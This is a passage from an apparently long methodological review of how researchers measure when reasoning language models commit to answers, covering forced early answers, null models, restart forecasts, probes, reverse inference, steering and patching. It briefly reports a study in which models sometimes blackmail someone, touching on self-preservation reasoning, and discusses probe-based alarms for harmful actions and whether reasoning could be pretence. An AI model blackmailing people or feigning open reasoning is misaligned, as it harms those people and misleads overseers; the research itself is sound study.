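Accuracy among unfinished runs fell in six of the seven rows because the runs that finished early were disproportionately correct. Answers within runs improved in every row, so the decline does not show that the models found the right answers early and then reasoned their way out of them. When the researchers raised the token limit for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 16,384, the pattern looked similar, but the improvement within runs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

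A token limit can also distort a sample by cutting runs off before the model finishes reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested how often a model commits to a wrong answer, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash without considering how the car will get there. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the reasoning model committed to the wrong answer in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the condition, and reasoning seemed to make this less likely. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the range was 85% to 100% and the apparent benefit disappeared. In the first experiment, 35 runs had seemed to avoid committing to an answer, but 31 of them had run out of tokens while the model was still reasoning.

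The models in Zhou and colleagues' experiments rarely lost a correct answer, so even perfect early stopping could improve accuracy only slightly. The researchers calculated that an ideal rule, which uses the correct answer to stop each run at its best check, would raise accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. It would also save 39% of the tokens. They then tested the smaller model with 44 rules that do not require the correct answer, and none improved accuracy while saving tokens. For small models on maths problems, early stopping is therefore mainly useful for saving tokens.

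### Sudden changes that average into a ramp

Averaging can hide how an answer forms even when a researcher includes every run. Suppose ten runs each contain 100 sentences, and in each run the model's confidence in its eventual answer jumps from 10% to 90% at a single sentence. The jump comes at sentence 5 in the first run, sentence 15 in the second, and so on up to sentence 95. The average rises by eight points every ten sentences. Halfway through, the average is 50%, a level of confidence the model has in none of the runs.

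Because reasoning texts differ in length, researchers often plot progress as a percentage of the whole text, which can smooth the curve further. If three runs all settle at their 100th token but are 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens long, the changes appear spread out, at 50%, 25% and 10%. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* plots accuracy this way at each tenth of the text, using the nearest break between reasoning steps. Percentages also depend on the run's final length, which is unknown while the model is still writing.

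Neuroscientists have long disputed whether a ramp in average activity reflects ramps or jumps in single trials. In their experiments, monkeys watched moving dots and reported the overall direction of motion with an eye movement. Averaged over trials, the activity of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain involved in such decisions, rises or falls gradually while the monkey watches. Many researchers took this as a sign that the neurons add up evidence until the monkey decides.

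Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted two models to the activity of 40 such neurons on single trials in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*. In the ramp model, a neuron's firing rate drifts noisily towards a limit. In the step model, the rate jumps once, at a random moment, to a higher or lower level. The step model fitted better for 31 of the 40 neurons. When the researchers aligned the trials to the estimated jumps, the average also showed a sharp step, but they acknowledged that this did not rule out ramps. An algorithm that looks for the best place to put a jump will find one in a noisy ramp too.

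Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the comparison favoured steps. They estimated that the monkey may have used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of a display that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and may have started using it at any point. The step model allowed a change at any time, but the ramp model required the ramp to start at the same time on every trial. A short ramp at an unpredictable time would therefore look like a step.

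They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each a separate piece of evidence. The neurons responded to later shapes as strongly as to earlier ones, which would not happen if each neuron jumped only once. In *Response to Comment on “single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”*, Latimer and colleagues replied that these objections concerned other tasks and possible extensions of the models and did not affect their original findings.

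Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramp model a more flexible link between accumulated evidence and firing rate. With this change, the ramp model explained about as many neurons as the step model. But for many neurons it needed so much noise that ramps became harder to distinguish from steps.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded up to 203 neurons at once, so they could combine many neurons within a single trial instead of averaging one neuron over many trials. The combined signal wandered up and down, and the differences between trials grew over time much as the theory of noisy accumulation predicts. The signal also helped predict the monkey's choice and how long the monkey took to make it. This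 is strong evidence for gradual accumulation in the group of neurons, but it doesn't show what each neuron does, because neurons that jump at different times could together produce a gradual signal, as Latimer and colleagues noted in 2015.

In language models, evidence from single runs mostly favours jumps. For example, Scalena and colleagues found jumps in GPT-OSS 20B's confidence in the answer it would give if made to stop reasoning. On MATH-500, this confidence was usually close to either its level without reasoning or its final level.

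Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead measured the outcome forecast, by restarting small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their reasoning on maths problems. They modelled the forecast in each run as a series of level stretches separated by jumps, which was roughly right. A trend appeared in 11% to 15% of the stretches modelled as level, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and at most 13% of runs showed signs of a long, gradual climb.

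This is compatible with another of their results that seems to conflict with it. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and got a wrong answer, the forecast of that answer climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. But Du and colleagues called a climb sudden only if a single step covered at least half of it, so a climb made up of four equal jumps would count as gradual.

### Every run has a last change

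Every run has a settling point, because in any finite series of stop-now answers, either the answer never changes or there is a last change. Finding a settling point is therefore not evidence of a decision. If someone tosses a coin 20 times, the results will almost always have a last switch between heads and tails, and the final streak will be two tosses long on average. To interpret a settling point, a researcher needs a null model, which predicts where the last change would fall if the model never committed to an answer.

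One simple null model places the changes of answer at random points in the text. With k changes, an average of 1/(k + 1) of the text comes after the last one, which is half the text for one change and an eighth for seven. So a language model could write half of its reasoning after its last change of answer without having decided anything at that point.

Datta and colleagues' smoothing leaves fewer changes, so the null model also predicts a longer stretch after the last change. A fair comparison would have to apply the same smoothing to the simulated runs.

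Another null model gives the answer a constant chance of changing between checks. *The Image Still Has a Say* measured which option was ahead at the start, at each quarter of the reasoning and at the end. An error counted as settled by the midpoint if the wrong option was ahead at the last three checks, which was true of 33.8% of errors. If the leading option had a 58% chance of staying the same between checks, this would happen about 34% of the time (0.58 × 0.58) without any moment of commitment. If each reading were an independent guess among four options, it would happen about 6% of the time. The readings therefore persist more than independent guesses would, but the 33.8% does not show that the model had committed to an answer by the midpoint.

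Researchers could estimate how often answers change from other questions and use that rate to simulate runs. If the model really settles on an answer, changes should be rarer towards the end of real runs than the simulation predicts. A simpler test is to compare the average lengths of the first and last unbroken stretches of the same answer, which should be about equal if changes are equally common throughout.

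The random walk in Rusconi and Valleriani's simulation also looks the same forwards and backwards, which the researchers used to generate the steps before each flash. The classifier's accuracy therefore rises before a flash in the same way that it would fall as a walker who started at a wall slowly drifted away. Drifting away takes longer in a larger room, so the classifier appears to succeed earlier there.

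Noise can also make an answer appear to settle later than it did. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* counts a run as committed to the correct answer only if every later forced answer is also correct. Suppose a model has the correct answer from the start and never changes it, but each forced answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong because of the interruption. The chance that 20 later checks are all correct is 0.95^20, or about 36%. More frequent checks would make the answer appear to settle even later.

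Du and colleagues used a null model to control for noise in their forecasts. For each combination of model and problem set, they simulated 1,000 runs in which the true forecast never changed, with realistic lengths and the random error of 50 restarts. They set the threshold for detecting a jump so that at most 2% of these flat runs appeared to contain one. Longer runs needed a stricter threshold because noise had more chances to produce an apparent jump. The researchers detected 17,310 jumps in real runs and kept the 7,563 that were very likely to exceed ten percentage points and that they could trace to a single step.

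### Restarting a model from the same text

The analogy with the brain fails on the source of noise, and this difference helps researchers. In the accumulator model of movement, noise arises inside the brain from moment to moment, whereas in a language model chance enters only when the program samples a token. Two runs with the same text so far are therefore in essentially the same state, even if they end differently.

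Restarting the model many times from that text therefore measures the outcome forecast without selecting runs by how they ended. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, a model working on a geometry problem wrote two sentences that looked equally important, each saying that it might have made a mistake. In the first, it suspected the setup of the problem, and the forecast of its eventual answer did not change. In the second, it suspected the coordinates of a particular point, and the forecast rose from about 52% to 94%.

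*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts to track the forecast probability of each possible answer. In the paper's example run, the most likely answer is 12 at first and 18 later. Overall uncertainty could be the same before and after the switch, so measuring only that would miss it. The paper applies the method to 16 open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, using three sets of maths problems and one of science questions.

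A forecast's typical error is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where N is the number of restarts. For a given N, the error is largest when p is 50%.

| Study | Restarts from each point | Typical error when the forecast is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | 16 | 12.5 points |
| Du and colleagues | 50 | 7.1 points |
| Bachmann and colleagues | 128 | 4.4 points |

The method takes a lot of compute. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues restarted the model every 16 tokens, so a 400-token run required about 416 continuations. Each continuation also needs a length limit that accounts for the text already written, so Bachmann and colleagues subtracted that text from the total allowance. Otherwise, later restarts would have had more room to reach the correct answer, and the forecast could have risen for that reason alone.

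Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count a model as committed from the first check after which the forecast of one answer stays at 80% or more until the end. Differences between runs of the same model on the same task accounted for about 64% of the variance in when this happened, more than differences between models and tasks. A given model may therefore have no typical point at which it decides, even on a single task. Models trained to follow instructions committed earlier on average than versions without that training, and a higher sampling temperature delayed commitment.

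Some of the variation between runs is probably noise. With 16 restarts, a forecast reaches 80% only if at least 13 continuations agree. If the true forecast were 90% throughout a run, each check would fall below this threshold about 7% of the time. Over ten later checks, the chance of at least one miss would be about even, and a miss would make the measured commitment too late. The researchers also left out runs in which no answer stayed above the threshold until the end, so their averages cover only runs that did commit.

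Du and colleagues found that the forecast of the correct answer was reliably above 50% from the first step to the last in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's runs without extended reasoning and in 61% of its runs with it. They conclude that extended reasoning helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But, as with long multiplication, a high forecast at the first step may only mean that the model will reliably work out the answer later. Du and colleagues also left out reasoning texts of more than 600 steps, which probably removed many of the harder problems. Forcing an answer at the first step of the same runs would show how many problems the model had already solved.

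## From a probe's reading to a claim about a decision

Suppose a researcher has ruled out noise and selective sampling, and a probe still predicts a model's answer early and accurately on new runs. The researcher concludes that the model had already decided. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, because it goes from a signal back to the process that may have produced it.

In 2006, Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such arguments in brain-imaging research. They have three steps:

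1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when mental process X was taking place.
3. Therefore, process X took place during task A.

In one of Poldrack's examples, researchers scanned people who could punish cheats in an economic game. Effective punishment activated part of the striatum, an area associated with reward, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. That conclusion does not follow unless reward is the only process that activates the area, and other processes may activate it too. Poldrack still considered such arguments useful for finding hypotheses to test.

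The argument about a language model has the same form. A probe reads "yes" at the end of a prompt, probes read "yes" when a model has decided on "yes", and so this model has decided. The second premise is weaker here than in brain imaging. Poldrack could look up hundreds of experiments whose tasks involved language, but nobody has a comparable collection of runs in which a model is known to have decided. Researchers label runs with the model's eventual answer, so a high AUC shows that the reading predicts the answer, but not how often the reading accompanies a decision.

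### How often a positive reading means a decision

Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much a reverse inference is worth. For a decision and a signal, the rule is:

P(decision | signal) = P(signal | decision) × P(decision) / P(signal)

The vertical bar means "given". P(decision) is the base rate, the share of all runs that contain a decision. P(signal) is the share of all runs that contain the signal, whether or not they contain a decision.

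Poldrack's own example was Broca's area, which researchers associate with language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If a new task had a 50% chance of involving language, activity in Broca's area would raise that to 69%. The odds would go from even to about 2.3 to 1, and this multiplier is called the Bayes factor. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. The factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack examined a much smaller cube of brain around the same point, and fell to 1.7 for a larger one.

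Suppose a model makes an early decision in 5% of runs, and a probe gives a positive reading in 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 contain an early decision, and the probe detects 45 of them. It also gives a positive reading in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 positive readings, or 32%, therefore come from runs with an early decision.

| Share of runs with an early decision | Chance that a positive reading indicates one |
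|---|---|
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

The probe is equally good in every row, with a Bayes factor of 9. Its AUC would also be the same, because AUC does not depend on how common the positive cases are. To reach 90% in the top row, the probe could give false positives in no more than about 0.5% of runs without a decision.

The base rate probably differs a lot between tasks. In Datta and colleagues' tests, the answer Qwen3-4B would give if stopped early almost never changed when it was choosing a tool, but usually changed on numeric problems. An early positive reading is therefore more trustworthy when the model is choosing a tool.

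The 90% and 10% are invented, and nobody knows the true figures for real probes. Researchers could estimate them using prompts that make clear whether a choice has been made. Some of Shkolnikov's prompts, for example, stated the model's secret choice, while others left it open. A probe that gave equally confident readings for both kinds would not be detecting decisions. But these prompts are artificial, so the error rates might differ for ordinary questions.

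### When reverse inference works

Hutzler (2014) defended the method in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* by calculating the strength of a reverse inference within a single task. A brain area may respond to dozens of processes across all tasks, but only a few are likely to occur in any one task, and the area's activity may distinguish between those quite well. Poldrack (2013) responded to an early online version in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* He accepted the analysis but objected that neuroscientists rarely use reverse inference this way and usually turn to it when an unfamiliar task produces activity they did not expect.

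Answer probes are closer to the case that Hutzler defends. Researchers usually train and test them on the same task, such as judging sentences about sport, so they need to know which other processes could produce the signal in that task, but not in every other task.

Another defence avoids the base rate. The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed comparing how likely the signal is under each competing hypothesis, as Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. The comparison shows which hypothesis the signal favours and by how much, but not how probable each one is.

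The choice of rival therefore matters. In the example with 1,000 runs, the probe gave 95 false positives. Suppose 80 of them came from 100 undecided runs about famous footballers, for whom the usual answer is "yes". A positive reading is nine times as likely when the model has decided as it is across all undecided runs, but only 1.1 times as likely as it is in the undecided runs about footballers (90% against 80%). For a question about Mbappé, the reading would then be almost worthless as evidence of a decision, even though the probe does well overall.

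A dispute about pain shows what can go wrong when researchers compare too few hypotheses. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used Neurosynth, an automated database of brain-imaging studies, to argue that activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is a selective sign of pain. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, Tal Yarkoni, who created the database, objected that the argument rested largely on comparing pain with three other groups of terms. Lieberman and Eisenberger also compared how statistically certain each association was, when they should have compared how probable each process was.

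Base rates were a problem there as well. Neurosynth's default setting gave every process a prior probability of 50%, although pain appeared in 3.5% of the studies in the database and memory in 16%. Even the real frequencies would only have measured how often neuroscientists study pain, which may differ from how often people feel it.

Philosophers call this danger choosing the best of a bad lot. An early decision can seem like the best explanation in the same way if a study compares its probe only with guessing. Calzavarini and Cevolani separate reverse inferences that suggest a hypothesis worth testing from those that justify accepting it. Most probe results so far are good examples of the first kind, because they give researchers a reason to look for an early decision and suggest where to look.

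### What else a probe may detect

Several other things could produce an accurate early reading. Each calls for a different control.

| What the probe may detect | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The content or topic of the prompt | A modern device in a historical scene | A classifier that sees only the text |
| Difficulty | Problems that the model usually solves | Comparisons among equally difficult questions |
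| The usual answer to this kind of question | "Yes" for famous footballers | Predicting different outcomes from the same prompt |
| A general concept | "This sounds odd" | New prompts where the concept and the answer come apart |
| Information that any network would pass along | Which words the prompt contains | The same probe on an untrained network |
| Chance patterns in the data | The best result from many layers | The whole analysis repeated with shuffled labels |

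A researcher could test whether a probe detects a concept or the model's answer by reversing the question. Suppose the probe was trained on "Is this sentence plausible?" and is then tested on "Is this sentence implausible?" A probe that detects implausibility will now give the wrong prediction, whereas one that detects a "no" answer will still be right. Even if the probe fails, the model may have decided early whether the sentence is plausible and worked out later whether that means "yes" or "no".

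Predicting different outcomes from the same prompt is the most demanding control in the table, since it holds the topic, the difficulty and the usual answer constant. It is impossible at the end of the prompt, where every run has the same activations. Once the model has written, say, 100 tokens of reasoning, the runs have diverged, and a researcher can test whether a probe separates those that will end in "yes" from those that will end in "no". But the texts now differ too, and some may already hint at the answer, so the text classifier should get those tokens as well as the question.

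Shuffled labels are the weakest control and mainly expose mistakes in the procedure, such as test questions that also appear in the training set. They are more useful when a researcher has searched many layers for the best result. If 32 layers each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, and repeating the entire search with shuffled labels would estimate it. This risk hardly matters for an AUC of 0.99 but could matter for one of 0.60.

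### Predicting success after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early a probe can predict whether a model will solve a maths problem. The model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1% of 750 easy problems and 32.1% of 750 hard ones. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. David interprets this as an internal self-assessment that emerges within a few tokens.

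Using equal numbers of easy and hard problems makes difficulty a rather useful clue, particularly since David left out the middle level. Someone who knew only which set each problem came from could predict success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one. That person would be right 76.5% of the time, about as often as the probe, with an AUC of 0.77.

The results within each set are a fairer test. The probe's AUC was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones after four tokens, and 0.84 and 0.76 after 32 tokens, so the activations contained more information than whether a problem was easy or hard. But each set combined two of the benchmark's five difficulty levels, so the probe could still have used differences in difficulty within a set.

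David also compared the probe with predictions based on the length of the text so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token. The best of these had an AUC of 0.59. Length and uncertainty contain little information about the problem itself, so the comparison doesn't test the main alternative to the probe, a classifier that reads the problem. Such a classifier might have predicted success nearly as well.

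The limit of 512 tokens per reply creates another difficulty, because 566 of the 1,500 runs were unfinished when they reached it. If David counted unfinished runs as failures, they would account for most of the roughly 620 failures, and the probe may largely have predicted which replies would be long. David acknowledges other limitations, including that the experiment used only one set of problems and did not test whether changing the activations would change the outcome.

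As with long multiplication, even a perfect forecast of success would not show that the model had already found an answer.

### Signals in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

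*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of AI models has a similar problem. Many of the field's methods produce convincing findings even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. To measure this for probes, the researchers used BERT, an older language model from Google. They trained probes to tell from its activations whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Then they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, trained the probes again, and repeated this 100 times.

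The comparison gives a p-value, the chance of a result at least this good if the trained network were no different from the random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks and the usual 5% threshold, the trained network passes the test only if no more than four of the random ones match it. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none passed. The later layers came closer than the earlier ones.

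A probe can do well on a random network because the network still turns different words into different numbers. "Awful" produces a recognisable pattern in the activations, and a probe can learn that sentences with this pattern tend to be negative, even though the network has not computed their sentiment. For grammatical categories, only the middle layers of BERT did better than the random networks.

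In a third test, on a small model called Pythia, probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe explained about 45% of the variation using only the lists of numbers that Pythia assigns to tokens before the first layer. It still explained about 38% after those numbers had passed through random layers. Probes did better on the trained layers than on the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have credited the trained layers with much information that was present before the first layer.

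For an answer probe, a researcher could feed the same prompts to an untrained copy of the model and train a probe on its activations to predict the trained model's answers. Any success would have to come from the prompts, since the untrained copy cannot have decided anything. The researcher would then measure how much better the probe does on the trained model. The paper rightly calls this a low bar. Random layers mix the words of a prompt crudely, so a capable text classifier would be harder to beat.

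The paper also warns against measuring one thing and making a claim about another, such as finding that a probe can read a concept and reporting that the network computes it. More data would not fix this mistake, because even a very precise AUC would not show whether the probe had detected a decision or the topic of the question.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A high score also doesn't show how much a piece of information matters to the activations. In one speech model, Shen and colleagues could identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible labels, so these accuracies don't show that the speaker's identity shapes the activations more.

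Their alternative is an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction by predicting the activations from a list of known features. The researchers then remove one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. If removing grammatical category makes no difference while the words remain in the list, grammatical category adds nothing beyond what the words already supply.

To apply the method to early answers, a researcher could predict the activation at the end of the prompt from the topic, the difficulty, the correct answer and the answer the model later gives. If leaving out the model's answer makes the prediction worse, the activation contains information related to that answer that the other three factors don't account for. The test depends mostly on questions the model gets wrong, because otherwise its answer and the correct one are the same. It is also correlational, as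 Shen and colleagues say of their own work.

Information can be present and easy to read without affecting what happens next. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), among others, have made this point about the brain. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will classify the object.

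Hu and colleagues set out what a researcher has to establish between finding a signal and explaining a mechanism. For an early answer signal, their list would look like this:

| What to establish | Application to an early answer |
|---|---|
| The result does not depend on one way of measuring | Probes and forced answers give the same timing |
| The signal is in the part of the system being studied | The answer is at this token, or spread over many |
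| The model uses the information | Changing it changes the later computation |
| The part has the proposed role | It carries the answer, and does not just make the model more confident |
| The parts work together as proposed | Later tokens retrieve the answer from the prompt, or compute it again |
| The explanation holds elsewhere | It survives new wordings, tasks and models |

Researchers need not follow this order, and most early-signal studies have good evidence for only one or two rows. Boppana and colleagues' results illustrate the second row, since a probe that read one token at a time missed answers that a probe pooling many tokens could predict.

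How the parts of a system work together can matter even when a signal clearly precedes an action. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted which movement would follow. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently, either side could preserve the plan and restore it in the other. Recordings alone could not have shown this, because both sides predicted the movement from the beginning.

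A language model might also store an answer in more than one place, or recompute it from the question each time the answer is used. A probe would give much the same reading in either case, but it would make sense to say that the model had kept an early decision only if it had stored the answer.

### Prediction and intention

Some uses of a probe don't require the model to have decided anything. Weiskopf (2021, *What Decoding Can't Do*) distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In the predictive kind, a signal only has to be a reliable indicator of a mental process, as a fever is of an infection. In the functional kind, the signal is supposed to be part of what carries out the process. Weiskopf argues that many studies have evidence for the predictive kind but draw conclusions of the functional kind.

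One reason is that classifiers ignore the direction of cause and effect. A classifier can infer this morning's rain from wet umbrellas as easily as it can predict this afternoon's rain from clouds. Classifiers also pick up traces of a process far from where it takes place. Weiskopf mentions a study that decoded reward processing from 30% of the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain.

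A program that stops a model early to save tokens only needs the probe to predict whether further reasoning will change the answer. When the probe correctly predicts that it won't, the program saves the same number of tokens whether the probe has detected a decision or an easy question. What the probe detects still matters somewhat in practice, because a probe that relies on the topic may fail when users start asking about something else. Its owner should therefore test it on the kinds of question users will ask.

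An alarm for harmful actions also needs only prediction, but the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose one run in 1,000 leads to a harmful action, and a probe again detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a more careful check by another program, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to accuse the model of planning harm.

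Showing that a model intends an action takes much more than predicting the action. A person who intends to catch a train will run if they are late and take a taxi if the bus doesn't come. To attribute a similar intention to a model, a researcher would want evidence that it represents the outcome, that this representation guides its behavior, and that it finds another way when the first is blocked. A probe that predicts a tool call before the reasoning begins provides none of this evidence by itself, since the call may simply be the model's usual response to that kind of request.

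The claim that a model's reasoning is a pretence needs more evidence than an early probe reading. Suppose a probe reads the right answer with 95% confidence from the first sentence, and the model writes another 300 words before giving it. The model may be presenting a settled answer as if it were still open, checking the answer, or writing at length because its training rewarded long reasoning on every question. All three would produce the same early reading and the same long text, so the Bayes factor between any two of them is close to 1, however accurate the probe is.

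Telling checking, habit and pretence apart requires situations where they would lead to different results. If the model is checking its answer, it should correct itself more often when its first answer is wrong than when it is right. If it writes out of habit, it should produce about as much text whether or not anything depends on how the reasoning looks. Pretence would be more plausible if the model wrote as though undecided only when it had reason to expect a reader.

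## Whether the early signal affects the answer

Researchers can test whether an early signal helps produce the answer by pushing the activations along a chosen direction, removing part of them, or copying in activations from another run. These methods test different things, and none alone can show that the model had decided.

### Pushing a signal

Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a total is above zero. An early signal contributes between −1 and 1 to the total, and the reasoning contributes between −5 and 5. If a researcher adds 12 to the early signal, the model answers "yes" every time. This shows that the signal can influence the answer. But in an ordinary run, the signal is only a slight bias that the reasoning can easily outweigh.

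The size of the push therefore matters, and the two studies of signals before the reasoning used large ones. In both, a strength of 1 covers the whole distance between a typical "no" and a typical "yes". Cox and colleagues used strengths from 2 to 20. Esakkiraja and colleagues started at 4 for Qwen3-4B, which flipped only 6% to 16% of its decisions. The high flip rates came at a strength of 12, so they are weak evidence of what the signal does at its natural size.

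Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off. Steering it towards a tool call at a strength of 12 flipped 29% of decisions on one set of requests and 27% on the other, compared with 62% and 53% when the model reasoned. If steering mainly changed a decision that was already complete at the prompt, reasoning should have made little difference. The reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, or it may just have given the researchers more tokens to steer.

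Because their steering continued into the answer itself, Cox and colleagues remain agnostic about whether they changed an earlier commitment.

### Removing a signal

Removing a signal tests whether the model needs it to produce its answer. If the answer stays the same, the signal may be unnecessary, or another part of the network may have taken over. When two routes can each produce the answer, blocking only one doesn't change it. Similarly, the mice in the motor planning experiment recovered when researchers silenced only one side of the brain.

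Reasoning text shows the same kind of compensation. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a scenario where the models sometimes blackmail someone. For each model, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and restarted the model 100 times from each sentence. When they replaced a sentence with one that meant something else, the model often expressed the original idea again later. By this simple test, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important.

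When the researchers then counted only the runs in which the idea never came back, sentences that planned the blackmail affected the outcome more than the others did, and sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. Removing an early answer signal presents the same difficulty, because the model can work out the answer again from the question, which is still in the text.

### Copying activations from another run

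Researchers can also use patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Ma and Rui did this with rhymes. Because the model produced the copied activations, researchers don't have to choose a strength. They can also often predict exactly which answer should follow.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used patching to test whether models use the intermediate results they write down. They gave Qwen3-4B a list of invented facts and asked it questions that required linking two to six of them and writing down the result of each step. For each step, they also ran the model on a second version of the facts, in which that step had a different result. They then copied the activations for the different result into the original run, without changing the text.

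Copying activations at layer 8 of 36 changed the model's final answer to the one predicted beforehand in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations were copied to a random position. Copying had no effect from layer 20 upwards, probably because later tokens can still pick up the original word from the lower layers, which the edit doesn't change.

Changing the word in the text produced the predicted answer more often, in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's answer depends on its written steps. But a text edit replaces the word at every layer, while copying at layer 8 does not, so the lower figure for copying may equally understate that dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also warn that copying in the lowest layers is almost the same as replacing the word.

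### An agent in a grid world

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports edits to both text and activations in one task. GPT-OSS 20B had to move through a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, it saw the whole grid but not its earlier moves. It reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens and then moved left, right, up or down.

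The researchers analysed 1,276 of these decisions and forced an answer at up to 80 points in each. The average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. The preferred move switched six times on average before settling, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

The model does seem to have settled on a move, because switches became much rarer as the reasoning went on. The chance that the preferred move would be different at the next check fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. A settling point alone proves little, since every run has a last switch, but a constant rate of switching would not produce this decline. The model was not fully committed even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, as there was still an 8.9% chance of at least one later switch.

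In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text stated the move. The preferred move had settled before that point in all but one of them, by a median of 523 tokens. But the researchers counted a sentence as stating the move only if it was a conclusion that named the eventual move and the text mentioned no other move afterwards. The text typically first mentioned a possible move about 30% of the way through, and only 37% of decisions had settled before then. The 523 tokens are therefore a lead over the text's firm conclusion, and a reader might have guessed the move much sooner.

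To test whether the text influences the move, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. In forced answers across 396 such pairs, the move from the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much text they transplanted, compared with 13% to 17% for the move from the prompt's original decision.

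This happened even with only the first tenth of the reasoning. That probably doesn't mean the other decision was complete by then. About two thirds of the sentences written before the preferred move settled were about reading the grid, so transplanted text could mislead the model about where it was and lead it to choose a move that suited the wrong position.

In another test, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. They then forced the model to answer.

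| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Forced answer switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the forced answer in 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence caused most of the switches. However, these answers were forced immediately after the insertion, and B. Zhou and colleagues found that such answers can change while the final answer stays the same.

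Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail usually had little effect on the model's final action. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The grid-world insertions therefore show that the model's current preference is easy to change, but not that its final move would have changed.

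Finally, Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the last 12 or so tokens of the reasoning before the forced answer.

| Edit to the activations | Switched to the intended move | Any change of move |
|---|---|---|
| Push in a direction associated with a move | 3.6% | not given |
| Push of the same size in a random direction | 3.6% | not given |
| Copy a small part of the activations from another run | 0% | not given |
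| Copy the whole 12-token state from another run | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Skip one component of one layer | no intended move | up to 29.2% |

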